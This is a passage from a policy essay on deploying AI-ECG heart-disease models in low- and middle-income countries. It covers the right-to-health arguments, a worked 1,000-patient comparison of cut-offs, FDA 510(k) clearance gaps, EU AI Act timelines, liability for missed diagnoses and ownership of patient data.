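Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, reach a similar position from human rights law. The main treaty gives everyone a right to the highest attainable standard of health, and governments must move towards it as fast as their resources allow. That standard rises as technology improves, so vaccines, once a new invention, are now something governments owe people. A United Nations committee adds that care must be available, accessible, acceptable and of good quality. Prince and colleagues argue that wider access may justify some loss of accuracy, so governments should not restrict medical AI without good reason and may have a duty to invest in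 it.

Their argument covers only tools that evidence shows to be better for the population than existing care. They accept that poor care can be worse than none, since a wrong diagnosis can lead to harmful treatment, and they put safe food and water ahead of AI. They say much of their analysis applies to high-income countries, although they think the duty exists elsewhere in proportion to a country's resources.

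### The case against a lower standard

Opponents see a lower standard for poorer patients as unjust. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that LMICs could become testing grounds for tools that nobody has properly validated. A missed case also does more damage where scanners are scarce. Prince and colleagues' own account partly supports this objection, because they hold that people in rich and poor countries are entitled to the same standard of health.

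Some of the harm would be hard to see. A clinic that scans only flagged patients never learns how many cases the model missed. Wits University warns that a seemingly objective assessment of need in southern Africa may instead reflect who can get to a clinic and which clinics have digital systems. A ministry that used AI-ECG results to decide where to open heart clinics would tend to favour districts that already had ECG machines.

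A tool that handles routine cases may also reduce the political pressure to train doctors. Dawan Africa, an online publication, argues that in a run-down health system AI becomes a substitute for investment. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* argues that AI cannot work effectively or ethically in health systems that lack basic resources, and that spending on it there may do more harm than good. In *The AI revolution in African healthcare*, Namaganda (2026) has similar doubts about a plan by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI to support 1,000 African clinics by 2028. The plan's $50 million comes to $50,000 per clinic, part of it in technical support.

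The argument about lost investment is a prediction about politics, and it fits some tools better than others. A chatbot that answers patients' questions could make a health worker seem unnecessary, but an ECG model creates more work for sonographers because every patient it flags needs a scan.

The expert in Whitehead (2026), *‘AI Is Not There to Replace a Physician’*, takes a middle position and thinks AI could ease staff shortages and late diagnosis in Africa, but only if developers build it around local problems and validate it on local data.

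Neither side would defend a model that does worse than existing care, but they disagree about whether to treat that care as fixed. Vota compares the model with the clinic as it is today, while his opponents compare it with what the clinic might have become if the same money had been spent on it instead.

### A comparison on 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 adults visit a clinic and 50 of them have LVSD. Suppose also that everyone the model flags or a health worker refers gets an echocardiogram, and that the echocardiogram is always right.

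| | Correct diagnoses of LVSD | Missed cases | Needless scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing care, clinic without a doctor | 5 | 45 | 20 |
| Existing care, teaching hospital | 23 | 27 | 46 |
| Imported model, original cut-off | 13 | 37 | 25 |
| Same model, locally adjusted cut-off | 37 | 13 | 249 |

The model's figures come from the Russian test of the Mayo model, which caught 27% of cases at its original cut-off and 73% at a cut-off of 0.0239. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, because the model would probably catch more cases among clinic patients. The figure of 23 diagnoses in the teaching hospital is based on the assumption that doctors find 46% of cases, as they did by one estimate in the usual-care group of the Nigerian trial. The other figures for existing care are assumptions.

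With these numbers, the better-than-nothing argument holds for the clinic, where there is no doctor and the unadjusted model more than doubles the number of diagnoses. It doesn't hold for the hospital, because the model finds 10 fewer people than the doctors there do.

The result depends mainly on the share of cases that existing care already finds. The unadjusted model finds more cases than existing care if that share is below 27%, and the adjusted model does if it is below 73%. A model as sensitive as the South Korean one was in Kenya (95.6%) would find more cases than almost any existing service. A hospital can measure its own share during the silent trial by recording which patients its doctors would have sent for a scan without the model.

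Doctors can also use the model in addition to their own judgement. If the hospital's doctors keep scanning everyone they suspect and also scan everyone the unadjusted model flags, they would find about 30 of the 50 cases, assuming the model catches 27% of the people they miss. But if they cancel scans because the model's result is negative, they could diagnose fewer cases than before. A breathless patient should therefore get a scan whatever the model's score is.

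The adjusted cut-off finds the most cases but needs 286 scans. If the clinic could do only 100 scans and started with the patients with the highest scores, it would find about 19 cases. That is more than the unadjusted model finds, but fewer than the teaching hospital's doctors find with 69 scans.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from delay. If the clinic without a doctor runs a silent trial on its next 1,000 patients, it misses the eight extra diagnoses that using the unadjusted model would have produced. If it has enough scanners, using the adjusted cut-off afterwards would make up for that within about 400 more patients. The actual harm from waiting is lower, because people whose scans show LVSD during the trial are treated too.

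The numbers are not enough to decide whether it is just to offer a poor district a test that misses 37 of 50 cases. They do show that a ministry can often do something other than use the model unchanged or go without it, since adjusting the cut-off requires no new technology. If the ministry still starts with the unadjusted model, it should set a date for testing the model locally and publish how many cases the model missed.

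### What regulatory approval shows

A hospital might hope a regulator has already established that a product helps patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed for studies of patients' health and followed links from the FDA's device summaries to a US government register of clinical trials.

They found registered trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve devices had results on the register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Another 28 measured accuracy or a similar stand-in, and three measured things such as workflow.

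Heart devices were more likely than most to have registered trials. Twelve of 126 had them, compared with 3 of 1,059 radiology devices. But 42% of the heart trials excluded pregnant women, so those trials offer little help to a maternity hospital looking for peripartum cardiomyopathy. Of the 34 trials, 23 took place only in the United States.

The team found tests of three devices, but some of the other 1,354 may have been tested too. Manufacturers may have unpublished studies, and the team couldn't read every FDA summary in full. A trial that began after clearance would not normally appear in the summary. The team also didn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, so the gap may be common to medical devices in general.

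The gap is unsurprising given how clearance works. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports 1,614 US authorisations by June 2026, 96.2% of them through a route called 510(k). Under 510(k), a company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, as the makers of EchoNext did. If the older product was never tested in a trial that measured patients' health, the new one can reach the market without such a trial too, and a third product can then use the second as its precedent.

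Companies often use FDA clearance to sell their products abroad, including in countries without the means to assess AI themselves. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* points out that relying on American or European approval assumes that their criteria suit low- and middle-income countries. A hospital in Kampala can take clearance as evidence that a company satisfied the FDA about a stated use, but not as evidence of how the product will perform on the hospital's own patients.

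The lack of outcome trials is less worrying for an LVSD model than for a new drug. An echocardiogram confirms each diagnosis, and the drugs that follow are known to reduce deaths, so better detection should help patients who can get both. But a later trial of a language model at Penda Health in Kenya showed that this kind of inference can fail. The trial covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better clinician decisions but no significant change in patients' short-term health.

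Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, according to epocrates. So few treatments failed that the AI had little room to improve the result. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true effect could have been anywhere from about a fifth fewer failures to two-fifths more. The range is probably wider because the trial randomised clusters rather than individual patients. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* found no randomised study in Africa in which an AI tool had improved people's health.

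Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that developers test each tool on varied existing data before clearance, then on at least 500 patients in real clinics, and finally in trials that measure health in at least 2,000 patients. The Kenyan trial suggests that 2,000 would often be too few, since it had almost five times as many patients and still could not rule out a modest benefit.

### The rules in late 2026

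The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that data match the place of use. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to document the origin of their data, look for harmful biases and identify gaps. The data must also take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is meant to work.

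That requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act's last rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The date for high-risk AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Another law firm, Cobalt, lists medical devices among those products.

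The requirement may also change before then. The July amendment lets the Commission limit parts of the Act where product law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a separate December 2025 proposal to make medical device law the main framework for such tools.

Even if it were in force, the clause would do little directly for a Ugandan hospital. It applies to the setting the developer intends the system for, so a company that names only European hospitals needs data that suit those hospitals. The Ugandan hospital can still use the clause by asking whether the company's stated setting includes Uganda and, if so, which data support that claim.

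According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the FDA's guidance recommends trials on new patients but does not require them, even for high-risk tools. The FDA also accepts plans in which a manufacturer sets out future changes to its software. A hospital abroad should ask whether a product has such a plan, because the software could change after the hospital tests it locally.

WHO gives the most explicit guidance on testing. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, its regulatory guidance calls for a clearly stated use, validation on representative outside data and stronger monitoring after launch. WHO's separate ethics guidance has six principles, including inclusiveness and human well-being, which Vota reads as a reason to deploy AI in poorer countries. None of this guidance is binding unless a government adopts it.

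In LMICs, the most important rules are often general laws on medical devices and personal data. A study cited in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* found that regulation in selected African countries was fragmented and relied on these related laws rather than laws written for AI. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, for example, treats health information as sensitive and allows it to leave the country only with the patient's consent and confirmation of safeguards. India has regulated diagnostic software as a medical device since April 2020, and Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, has had specific rules for medical software since July 2022. A hospital should check with its own regulator whether a product needs local registration, even if it is approved elsewhere.

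### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

Suppose a model misses left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD) in a woman who dies six months later. The company might be at fault if it had exaggerated the model's accuracy, the hospital if it had never tested the model locally, and the doctor if he sent her home because of the score even though she was visibly breathless. Courts in most countries have had few such cases.

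A hospital that follows good practice may take on more of the legal risk. If it lowers the cut-off after testing the model locally, it is using a setting the seller did not choose. If it scans only the patients the model flags, it is using the model to rule out disease, which the US terms for EchoNext exclude. Either way, the seller could argue that the hospital had gone beyond the product's terms. The hospital should get the seller's written agreement to the local cut-off and the planned use before launch.

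Doctors also face a risk if they disagree with a model. In a randomised study that Vota cites, participants were 23% more likely to hold a radiologist legally liable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. The study doesn't show how a Kenyan court would rule, but a doctor who fears blame may still refer every flagged patient, even where the queue for scans is already months long. A written policy on who gets the next scan would make the shortage the hospital's responsibility instead of the doctor's.

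*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, which discusses generative AI, argues against simply exporting rich countries' liability standards to poorer ones, because the cost could keep useful tools out of the places where doctors are scarcest. But it also warns that without shared standards, companies could launch risky products that no rich country would accept wherever oversight is weak, and leave patients to bear the consequences.

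A contract can cover part of this gap. The hospital can require the seller to report known errors, announce each new version, and accept liability for false statements about accuracy. The hospital can also name the person responsible for recalling patients if the model turns out to have missed them.

### Who owns the recordings and who profits

LMIC hospitals may supply the records a company needs and later have to buy the finished product. The Imperial College team, for example, uses Brazilian ECGs in its wider research, and nobody yet knows what, if anything, Brazilian hospitals would pay for its model.

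Some rich hospitals, such as NewYork-Presbyterian and the Mayo Clinic, already have a financial interest in products built on their data. A hospital in Kenya or India that supplies thousands of ECGs with matching echocardiograms could reasonably ask for a stake or a royalty too.

Free use of the model may be worth more to a hospital than a single payment. If a seller charged $3 per reading, a hospital that records 400 ECGs a month would pay $14,400 a year. The agreement should cover later versions, or the free model may soon be out of date.

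Several groups have tried to keep more control over their data:

- The team behind Brazil's CODE collection has made only 15% of it public.
- The researchers in Tamil Nadu opened their ECG dataset to non-profit researchers only.
- RAD-AID, a non-profit that supports radiology in poorer places, has data-rights policies, according to *From theoretical models to practical deployment*. The same paper describes Wadhwani AI in India and Ubenwa, a company based in Nigeria and Canada, which develop health tools themselves.

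These arrangements control access or build local expertise, but it is hard to find evidence that any of them has brought money or free software to the hospitals that supplied records. Keeping records on site doesn't guarantee these benefits either, because a hospital that joins federated learning without an agreement may have no claim on the finished product.

Owning the data also gives limited control if a foreign company owns everything else. ICTworks argues that African health systems that adopt AI come to depend on infrastructure they do not own and have little power to govern. A clinic that sends its ECGs to a remote server could lose the service if the company raised its price or closed. Software that runs on the clinic's own computer reduces that risk, provided the licence does not expire when the company stops supporting the software.

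Patients also have a claim, because a payment to a hospital may not reach the people whose hearts it recorded. The hospital could spend the money on scans for patients who cannot afford them. It should settle all these terms before sharing any records, because withdrawing the records later would not remove what a model had already learned from them.
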